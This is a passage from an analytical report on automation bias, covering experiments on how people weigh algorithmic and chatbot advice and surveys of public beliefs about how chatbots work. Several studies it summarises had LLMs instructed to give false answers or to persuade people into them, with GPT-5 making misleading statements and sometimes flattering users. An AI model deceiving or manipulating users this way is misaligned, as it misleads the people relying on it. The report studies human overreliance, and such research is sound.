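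An officer who prefers the computer's advice to a colleague's may still give it too little weight. If the algorithm is as accurate as she is and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for its advice is 0.5. If their errors are unrelated and its typical error is half of hers, the best weight is 0.8. Appreciation in this sense depends on how much weight people give one adviser relative to another, whereas automation bias depends on how much weight they give advice relative to what it deserves.

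Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the options participants chose between and in what they had already seen of the algorithm's performance. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion in people who had watched the algorithm err. Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation was weaker when the alternative was a participant's own estimate instead of another person's. It was also weaker among professionals who made forecasts regularly, which made them less accurate.

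*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which distrust of algorithms varied with the difficulty of the task, people's knowledge of AI and how much of the algorithm's workings they could see. An officer might therefore accept a new fraud score too readily in her first month, then ignore it for the rest of the year after one embarrassing error.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists predictions from an AI system and found that this did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. Both sets of information came partly from the same X-ray, and the radiologists did not account for this overlap.

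Treating two estimates as independent is a bigger mistake the more strongly their errors are correlated. Averaging two equally accurate estimates halves the average squared error if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 10% if the correlation is 0.8. A radiologist who wrongly treats the AI as an independent second opinion will be too confident when it agrees with her, even if she generally gives it too little weight.

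### Choosing applicants with a biased adviser

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether public officials defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, and found no sign of this. In the second experiment, which did not use civil servants, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which used civil servants. The third experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

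Their result rules out special deference to computers in those tasks, but people can give too much weight to both human and automated advice. An official who accepts every referral from a colleague and every flag from a computer would treat the two sources the same.

A larger experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who acted as applicants. In one task they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other they received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much of the proceeds to return to the lender.

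The researchers then trained models to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left gender and nationality out. 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group had no AI, another had the fair models, and a third had the generic models with a warning that relying on them could lead to discrimination.

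The professionals followed the fair and generic recommendations to the same limited extent. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The recommendations still changed which candidates were chosen. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women and Germans. The fair version removed the preference for women but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic version, which strongly favoured men, led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians. A weak influence can matter if it always favours the same group. For example, employers choosing between a man and a woman for each of 1,000 jobs might, without an AI, choose 500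 of each. If an AI always recommended the man and employers then chose him 55% of the time, men would get 550 of the jobs and women 450.

The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as strongly with an AI as without one. Thirteen volunteers took part in follow-up interviews and workshops. They said they represented their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

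Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about automation bias. The models had no separate test set, so their accuracy may have been lower than it appeared, and professionals had some reason to distrust them. The generic hiring model was also more accurate than the fair one (91.3% against 84.5%). People who followed it were not necessarily overestimating how well it predicted performance, because an accurate prediction can still be an unfair basis for choosing people. The European Commission (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination, which could be true even if the overseers did not trust the models too much.

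### Correcting an AI's suggestions

People may let errors through if rejecting a suggestion means extra work. Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 paid online participants in the United States. Each saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had written the figures so that they could control the errors. Participants marked each figure correct or incorrect, and half also had to supply the right number for any figure they marked incorrect.

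The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. The researchers scored only the remaining seven, four of which were wrong. People who had to supply the correct number made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong suggestions but also rejecting fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% versus 66%, although the difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent. The abstract reports the extra overreliance but omits that accuracy did not fall.

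Neither score is impressive. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected them all without reading them would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted them all would have scored 43%.

This high error rate also affects the study's main finding about attitudes. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but this reduces overall accuracy only slightly when most suggestions are wrong. The next table compares two invented reviewers to show how much their accuracy depends on the error rate.

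| | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | Accuracy if 4 in 7 are wrong | Accuracy if 1 in 10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical reviewer | 70% | 25% | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Trusting reviewer | 60% | 15% | 70.7% | 82.5% |

The sceptic is slightly better when the system is usually wrong and clearly worse when it is usually right. An office that hired sceptics because of this experiment could therefore make less accurate decisions if its software is usually right. The researchers also measured attitudes instead of assigning them, so something else about the sceptical participants may have made them more accurate.

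Some of the participants' mistakes probably had little to do with deference. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, and only 31% of those that could be found only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. Accuracy fell to 21% on one table where the suggestion was correct for a technical reason. People who don't know the rules may get such cases wrong with or without an AI. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it cannot separate ignorance from automation bias as Skitka's comparison could.

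Two other changes made no clear difference. The first was offering half the participants a £0.75 bonus if they finished in the most accurate 10%. They did no better than the rest, but this is a weak test of whether incentives matter, since the bonus was worth about 7.5p to someone with an average chance of winning it. The second was whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback after each answer, so participants who failed to notice the early errors had no reason to lose confidence. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that seeing errors puts people off algorithms.

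### Do laboratory studies exaggerate the bias?

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suspected that much of the evidence for automation bias came from people with no reason to care about the answer. They counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it recruited workers from Amazon's online labour market for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their own work. Three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

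The pattern is plausible, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly. But the sample is small, and the breakdown of the nine positive studies adds up to ten. Counting the studies that did or did not find a bias also does not account for each study's size or the smallest effect it could have detected. Expertise, motivation and realism varied together, so the comparison cannot show which reduced the bias. Difficulty may have varied too, because most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which Ziadeh and Knoche say tends to increase reliance on AI.

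The pilots who shut down a healthy engine are a counterexample, because they were experts doing a realistic version of their job. The complacent experts in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* are another. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment fit the survey's pattern better, though predicting who could add up numbers is very different from making an ordinary hiring decision.

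Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from many experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

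Overreliance and underreliance can both produce that average. Skitka's students contributed only a small part of what they could have because they missed the aid's failures, while the recruiters and bankers lost money by overriding recommendations. Someone who knew only that a person and an aid had performed badly together could not tell which mistake to correct.

Low stakes probably inflate the bias in some experiments, since participants lose almost nothing by accepting a wrong answer, but other features of a laboratory may reduce it. Researchers have to plant enough failures to measure, so Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events and more than half of Beck and colleagues' scored suggestions were wrong. An officer whose software makes a serious error once in 500 files could work for months without seeing one, and may check less carefully as a result. The tasks are also short. Beck and colleagues'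 ten tables took about nine minutes at the average times they report, and they note that fatigue might have produced more overreliance in a longer session. Officials may also have managers who count the files they close or ask them to justify every override.

Short experiments are good at showing that a particular change, such as adding an aid or requiring a correction, alters what people do, but they are much less useful for estimating how often an official will accept a wrong output. Skitka's 65% is the share of six false instructions that students followed while also operating a joystick. A benefits office that wanted a figure for its own staff would have to measure it on its own kind of files, at its own error rate and under its usual workload.

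## Experiments with chatbots and other generative AI

The aids in those experiments gave people an instruction, a grade or a number. A chatbot answers in fluent prose, usually with reasons, and a user who doubts the answer can ask for more. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) argues that fluent explanations make an LLM's advice seem more credible. An LLM also writes about every subject in the same voice, so a user who can't check its answers in a given field has little to judge them by.

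Skitka's students knew that their aid covered only gauges and map markers. A housing officer can ask an LLM to summarise a file, explain a regulation or predict whether a tenant will fall into arrears, and its accuracy on one of these tasks is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The screen shows no error rate, and a supplier would struggle to give a single accurate figure because the rate would depend on what people asked.

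The reasons an LLM gives can also change with how the user asks for them. Okumura gave four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) six scenarios in which two things occurred together but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, each model pointed this out in 91.7% to 100% of its answers. When the prompt asked for practical advice based on the same figures, the range fell to 6.7% to 18.3%. A short follow-up prompt to reconsider the causal relationships restored the warning in at least 71.4% of cases for every model. An officer who asks what to do about tenants who miss appointments may therefore get a confident plan without the doubts the model might raise if asked what the same figures prove. Okumura tested only the models, so the study does not show how often readers would act on such a plan.

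It is uncertain whether fluency itself increases automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no direct test of it among the studies it identified.

### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants could choose to consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Each participant answered seven questions of a kind that brings a wrong answer to mind first. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

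The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the questions. After consulting it, they gave the same answer as the chatbot 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

The two percentages cover only the questions on which participants chose to consult the chatbot. Futurism reported them as results from an experiment "involving 359 participants", which makes it easy to think that four in five people copied the chatbot's mistakes. When the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, participants consulted it on 52.8% of questions and repeated its answer on 79.8% of those, so they repeated its mistakes on about 42% of all such questions (0.528 × 0.798).

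That choice also affects who is in the sample, because people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and people who enjoy effortful thinking consulted it less. The 79.8% therefore describes a relatively trusting group, on questions where they wanted help. It would be a poor forecast for an office that showed every officer an LLM's answer on every file. Some of the people who "followed" the chatbot would have given the same wrong answer without it, because the planted error was the answer that comes to mind first.

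Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids both problems.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. People consulted it on 52.8% of questions. If its presence made no difference on the other questions, accuracy fell by about 27 points on those where they consulted it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). For every 100 wrong answers they received, people repeated about 80 (79.8%), but they would otherwise have got only about 27 of those questions right. By this rough estimate, the chatbot caused about a third of the errors in which people repeated its answers.

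The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people who had it still answered about 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If they had behaved the same way at other error rates, a chatbot that was right only 36% of the time would have been enough for them to match people working alone. They would have done better still by checking its answers, but they were confident and so had little reason to. Their confidence averaged 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without, and was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

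Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every case in which a person consulted the chatbot and then repeated its wrong answer. But the answer alone does not show how much the person thought, so the count would also include somebody who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. The experiments also had no group that received the same answers from a person, so they cannot show whether people defer more to a chatbot than to a confident friend.

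The second experiment gave half of its 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per question. When the answers they requested were wrong, participants with the limit repeated 72.3% of them, compared with 74.6% for those without it. The theory that people defer because their attention is stretched predicts the opposite, and a pooled analysis of all three experiments weakly supports that prediction.

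In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they were given, while the other half rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A reviewer who weighs the effort of checking against what she stands to lose should behave this way. But the same participants got both the money and the feedback, so either could explain the improvement. A small bonus made no clear difference in the study by Beck and colleagues, which describes no feedback to participants.

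### People who stop saying "I don't know"

An officer who cannot tell from the file whether the £900 was a loan or a gift can leave the question open and ask the claimant. An LLM's summary gives her an answer she could write down instead. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers them an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong.

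In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. The gap widened to 44% against 3% in a repeat with prepared wrong answers. In another experiment, with 812 people, access to the AI lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% but raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

Financial incentives helped only a little. In the 812-person experiment, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They consulted the AI less often than unpaid participants and got 17% of the questions right instead of 10%, but they still declined only 2%. In a later experiment, participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question. Those with access to the AI declined 8% of the questions, while those without it declined 41%. The results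 were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may alter the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people used the same threshold with or without the AI but declined far less often with it because they thought it was probably right. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, answering raises expected earnings whenever one is more than 50% sure. If one reads the confidence ratings as percentages, the paid participants with AI were on average about 74% sure of their answers, and those without it about 38% sure.

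The paper argues that relying on advice that is usually wrong cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. However, participants had no obvious way to know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail, and someone used to getting correct answers from chatbots could reasonably have expected them here too. The experiments therefore show how people behave when their general experience of AI misleads them about a particular set of questions. They did not test how often people say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right.

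An LLM can contain better information about its own uncertainty than a reader gets from its prose. The probabilities from which it draws an answer can be used to measure its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Steyvers and colleagues, compared this measure with people's confidence in the same answers for three LLMs. People's confidence was generally less well calibrated than the model's and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence, so at least part of people's misjudgment came from how the explanations presented the answers.

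### A chatbot, a one-line hint and a human adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of the conversation around it. Participants answered 30 questions, mainly about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser before giving a final answer. The researchers secretly gave the adviser a true or false answer to argue for. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's initial answer.

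At the end of one of the four experiments, 420 students returned to the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some talked with GPT-4.5, which tried to persuade them out of the right answer. Others saw only a one-line hint stating that the wrong answer was correct. Of the students who talked with GPT-4.5, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the hint. The instructions said that the hint came from an experimental AI assistant, so an AI's answer alone changed few minds.

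The researchers also varied whether the assistant had been right on the first four questions and whether students learned the correct answer after each one. These are the shares of students who accepted the false answer after the fifth conversation.

| Assistant's first four answers | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

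With feedback, students became far warier of an assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them at least as often as one that had been right (48% versus 38%, a difference that could be chance). An officer who learns months later that a summary was wrong, or never learns, is closer to the students who got no feedback.

Some students without feedback noticed that something was wrong. In an earlier experiment with 128 students, those with the inaccurate assistant rated it as making more errors than those with the accurate one did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet on the final question, which the students had been unsure about, the accurate assistant persuaded 90% and the inaccurate one 89%. Skitka's students had also underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed its mistakes. Asking staff how much they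 trust a system may therefore be a poor way to find out how they use it.

Knowledge gave people some protection against false claims. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a person who was 90% confident in her first answer was about 17 percentage points easier to persuade of a true answer than a false one, compared with about one point for a person who was 50% confident. Confidence made the biggest difference among people who had been right to begin with. An officer who has read the forty-page file may therefore resist a false claim about the sister's transfer more easily than one who uses the summary because she has no time to read the file.

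The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online in the United States. The researchers called both "an advisor". Across all the conversations, 83% of the people talking to GPT-5 ended up agreeing with it, compared with 65% for human advisers. When the adviser argued for a false answer on the final question, GPT-5 persuaded participants 63% of the time and human advisers 33%.

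The human advisers were not as good at the job as GPT-5, so this result may not reflect special deference to AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as theirs. Even when arguing for the true answer, people made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. They also often had to defend an answer they had rejected.

The participants' guesses about their adviser are more informative. Of those who had talked to a person, 53% thought it was an AI, but this made no significant difference to how often they accepted the advice (51% and 47%). All but nine of the people who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, which leaves too few for a useful comparison in that group. The better explanation is that GPT-5 argued more persuasively. To test for deference to AI as such, researchers would have to show people the same text and change only its stated author, as the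 experiments on automated journalism did.

Two features of the design limit how far the results apply to ordinary chatbots. The researchers instructed the LLMs to persuade people and permitted them to give false information, whereas a hallucinated loan in a benefit file is usually not part of an effort to persuade. Each question also had two options, so an adviser always had a specific rival answer to defend. Participants were more likely to give in when the LLM had flattered them in its opening message, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they cannot say that it caused the change.

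### Doctors and recruiters

Most of these participants were students or online workers answering puzzles. Some evidence suggests that doctors rely too little on LLMs when working on medical cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without an LLM on up to six written cases in an hour. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for physicians with the LLM and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The LLM on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

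Doctors who copied the LLM would apparently have done better. That fits underreliance, but the doctors may also have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. The trial compared the average scores of doctors with and without access to an LLM, which cannot show how often doctors would accept a wrong diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial of GPT-4 in which doctors improved modestly. It also notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks, whereas its own system makes suggestions while the doctor is still talking to a simulated patient. Doctors who hear a suggestion before forming a view have no answer of their own to compare it with.

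Doctors can also rely too much on a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside category ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Professional knowledge helped, as it did for Jones and colleagues' confident students, but the effect was still large even though the ratings came without a persuasive explanation from an LLM.

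Hiring is closer to the decisions that officials make about individuals. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied people who received biased LLM recommendations about job applicants, and put their conclusion in the title: *No Thoughts Just AI: Biased LLM Hiring Recommendations Alter Human Decision Making and Limit Human Autonomy*. This agrees with the Joint Research Centre's finding that a biased recommendation can change which applicants succeed even if recruiters often reject it. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), which cites Wilson, Sim and colleagues, examines how people perceive their control when they recruit with generative AI.

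A change in decisions is enough to harm the applicants who lose out, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias, because a recruiter might accept a biased recommendation from a senior colleague just as readily. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared older algorithms with human advisers and found no extra deference to the algorithms. A fair comparison with an LLM would also require the colleague to give the same reasons in the same confident prose, because an unexplained recommendation would be less persuasive than a page of argument.

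### Fewer errors, and less chance of catching them

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on many tasks. The mistakes that remain may be harder to notice. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three often answered correctly but failed on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A user who had checked the models' answers to the easier questions would have had good reason to trust their answers to that one.

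The models that Jones and colleagues used differed in a similar way. On the same set of questions, GPT-4.5 abandoned the false answer it was supposed to defend in 4.6% of conversations. GPT-5 never abandoned its assigned answer in 702 conversations, though some of those answers were true. When defending false answers, GPT-5 also made misleading statements in more conversations (84%, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5). Because GPT-5 contradicted itself less often, it gave users fewer reasons to check its answers.

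Some evidence suggests that an assistant's good record makes people less careful, at least when they know about it. Among the students whose assistant had been right four times, 67% of those who received feedback then accepted a false answer, compared with 38% of those who received none. In the last experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. On the final question, it persuaded 90% of those for whom it had been right every time before, but the rise could be due to chance. The comparison is also skewed, because the design made three quarters of the first answers true and only half of the final ones. A fairer comparison, made afterwards, shows a rise from 74% to 90%, although another version of the analysis left it uncertain. Much of people's trust was present from the start, and there was clearer evidence that bad experiences reduced it than that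 good ones increased it.

Even so, a large drop in vigilance need not cancel the benefit of a better model. The number of errors that reach a decision is

*n* × *e* × *a*

where *n* is the number of files, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *a* is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. The next table uses invented figures for the housing office's LLM summaries.

| | Files | Wrong summaries | Share of wrong summaries accepted | Errors that reach a decision |
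|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Better model, equally careful staff | 1,000 | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Better model, less careful staff | 1,000 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Better model, less careful staff, wider use | 5,000 | 50 | 90% | 45 |

The better model makes 10 errors instead of 100, so although staff have almost stopped catching them, only 9 get through, down from 40. If staff stopped checking entirely, only 10 would. Carelessness alone can't undo this tenfold improvement because staff were already accepting 40% of the errors, and that share can rise at most two and a half times.

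Total harm could still grow in other ways. The nine remaining errors would do more harm than the original forty if they were, on average, more than about four and a half times as damaging. The office might also use the system for many more files, as in the bottom row, though people would have made errors in some of those extra files without it. Or the office might dismiss the second reviewer who used to read the file independently.

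The average also does not show that, for claimants whose summaries are wrong, the chance of somebody noticing falls from 60% with the older model to 10% with the better model and less careful staff. These claimants may also find it harder to persuade staff that there is a mistake, because the office has hardly ever seen the system fail.

### What participants thought the chatbot was doing

Shaw and Nave found that people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. They measured trust after the task, however, so people's experience of the chatbot may have influenced their ratings. People can also trust a chatbot for different reasons. One person may think that it looks up its answers, while another knows that it generates them but has found it useful for years. A trust scale would give both the same score, though only the first misunderstands how the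 chatbot works.

Jones and colleagues asked how often the adviser had been wrong and why. In the experiment with feedback, students who had received four wrong answers knew that the assistant was unreliable but had learned little about why. They rated accidental error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of seven), although the assistant had been instructed to give false answers. Jones and colleagues did not ask whether the students thought the answers came from stored records.

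One result does suggest a role for beliefs about how LLMs work. On the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when its earlier answers had all been right and 55% when half had been wrong. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may regard LLMs as more deterministic than humans, and so treat an LLM's past answers as a better guide to its next one. If so, people are wrongly assuming that an LLM that answers consistently also answers accurately.

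They also offer another explanation: human advisers often could not explain even a correct answer convincingly, so they earned less credit for being right. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Participants thought the accurate humans and the accurate LLM had made errors about equally often, but a good record led them to judge only the LLM more reliable. Researchers could test the first explanation by teaching some participants beforehand that an LLM may answer the same question differently on another run. If the effect comes from a belief that the machine is deterministic, these participants should give the LLM's record less weight, but give a human adviser's record the same weight as before.

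## Surveys of what the public believes generative AI does

Jones and colleagues inferred people's beliefs about LLMs from their behaviour, but pollsters have asked directly. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a tool like ChatGPT is doing when it answers a question. Of these, 45% said it was looking up the exact answer in a database, 21% said it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% said a human in the background was writing the reply. Only 28% chose the most accurate option, that it was using patterns it had learned to guess which words should come next.

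The institute itself published the 45% and 21% figures in a side note, which ghost-in-the-weights quotes on the forum LessWrong. It remarked that the question had not led to a larger conclusion. The 28% and 6% figures, and all the others from this survey, come from Mishra's (2026) reanalysis of the institute's public dataset in *How do people think AI works?*

Using chatbots did not seem to teach people how chatbots work. Among the about 30% of respondents who used them at least sometimes, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. The margin of error is 3.2 points for the whole sample and nearly six for this group, so the poll could have missed a small difference but probably not a large one.

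Frequent users did better on a separate question about how AI learns to write, as did graduates. In the whole sample, 39% correctly said that it had read huge amounts of text, 33% thought that programmers had written down rules, and 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 28% correctly answered the other question, about how AI produces its answers, so at least 11% of the sample knew that the model had learned from text but misdescribed how it answers. The two beliefs are compatible, because someone can imagine a machine that has read huge amounts of text and now looks up answers in it.

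### People with no opinion

The four answers to the main question add up to 100%, so the figures include no "don't know" responses. Yet 42% of the sample had never used a chatbot, and some of them presumably had no view before they were asked. The top row of the table gives the published figures. To show how much guessing could have affected them, each of the other rows removes the largest number of guessers that its assumption allows.

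| What people with no view did | No view | Database | Word prediction | Script | Human writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There were none | 0% | 45% | 28% | 21% | 6% |
| Guessed evenly among all four answers | 24% | 39% | 22% | 15% | 0% |
| Ruled out the human writer and guessed evenly among the other three | 63% | 24% | 7% | 0% | 6% |

In the middle row, a quarter of the guessers would have picked the human writer. Only 6% of the sample did, so guessers can make up at most 24% of it. The bottom row is calculated the same way from the 21% who chose the script. On these assumptions, between a quarter and nearly half of American adults already held the database belief before the survey. The true share could be lower still if guessers leaned towards the database because they associate databases with computers.

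### When "looks it up" is a fair answer

Some respondents who chose the database may have been thinking of a chatbot with search, for which the answer is partly right. In the same month as the Searchlight survey, Pew Research Center found that 65% of US adults at least sometimes came across AI summaries in their search results. People also ordinarily describe using these tools as "looking up" information. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 Americans, 60% said they had used AI to "look up the answer to a question". People who talk this way might choose the survey answer that used the same verb without having any theory of how the machine works.

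The supposedly correct answer also has problems. It uses the word "guessing", which people who find a chatbot useful may reject simply because it is unflattering. Lin accepts that next-word prediction accurately describes the mechanism, but he considers it a misconception to treat that as the whole story. Developers train the model further on human preferences and connect it to other software, which changes what it can do. One of his examples is GeneGPT, in which a language model can query the US government's biotechnology databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who said that GeneGPT looks up its answers in a database would have been largely right.

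A better survey would name a product, say whether its search function was on, offer "don't know" and let people choose more than one answer. It could also ask about the consequences of how a chatbot works, such as whether a document with a particular court hearing date has to exist if the chatbot gives that date. People can answer that correctly without having heard of word prediction, and their answers are better evidence of whether they would open the file to check.

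### Explanations in people's own words

In interviews, people can describe a chatbot in their own words instead of choosing from a list of answers, but these studies include too few people to estimate what percentage of the public holds a belief. The belief that chatbots retrieve their answers also comes up in interviews, so the wording of the Searchlight question cannot be its only source.

*How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023) asked people who had used an AI chat alongside a web search where they thought the chat's answers came from. Some had no idea. Several suspected that the chat drew on the web results, perhaps by copying text from the first few, but most of these guesses were wrong or incomplete.

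*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) sorted users' accounts of how ChatGPT produces a reply into three types. In the "magic" account, a message goes to a model or a database and an answer comes back. In the "super searcher" account, ChatGPT runs a live keyword search of the internet, or of a database taken from it, and combines what it finds. In the "stochastic parrot" account, which only users with a technical background gave, ChatGPT strings words together by probability.

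The super-searcher account is more sophisticated than the database answer in the Searchlight survey because it includes a step where the machine combines material. A person who holds it might therefore expect mistakes even when the sources are good. The account was a poor description of ChatGPT in early 2023, but it is a reasonable description of a chatbot that searches the web today.

People also combine explanations that a multiple-choice question would make them choose between. In *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), four interviewees described ChatGPT as a tool that mines or scrapes internet data and mixes existing knowledge with predictive algorithms. They could reasonably have chosen either the database or word prediction in the Searchlight question, but either answer would have left out part of their view. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025),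 which was mainly about where users' data goes, one participant was unsure whether a database was involved, saying the query went to Google "or maybe the database that Google has".

Some students give a more accurate account. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) analysed students' explanations of why AI systems hallucinate. Most blamed the way the systems generate text, and over 40% of the comments on that theme mentioned predicting the next word from statistical patterns. One student wrote that the responses "are not retrieved from a database". The 40% figure is not comparable with Searchlight's 28%, because a question about errors prompts people to think about their causes.

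Lin also cites Brachman and colleagues (2025), who found that users confuse generation with search, and Li, Kim and Lou (2026), who reported from focus groups that laypeople's theories about chatbots shape how they interact with them. The second finding comes closest to linking belief with behaviour, although people in a focus group may be wrong about why they act as they do.

### Expecting mistakes

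People can be careful with a chatbot without understanding it, as long as they expect it to make mistakes, and most Americans do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 US adults in May 2025, and 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes.

In the Searchlight survey, 51% knew what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Mishra concludes that half the public does not know that AI can make things up. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the question tested whether people knew the term, and someone who has often caught ChatGPT making errors may never have heard it.

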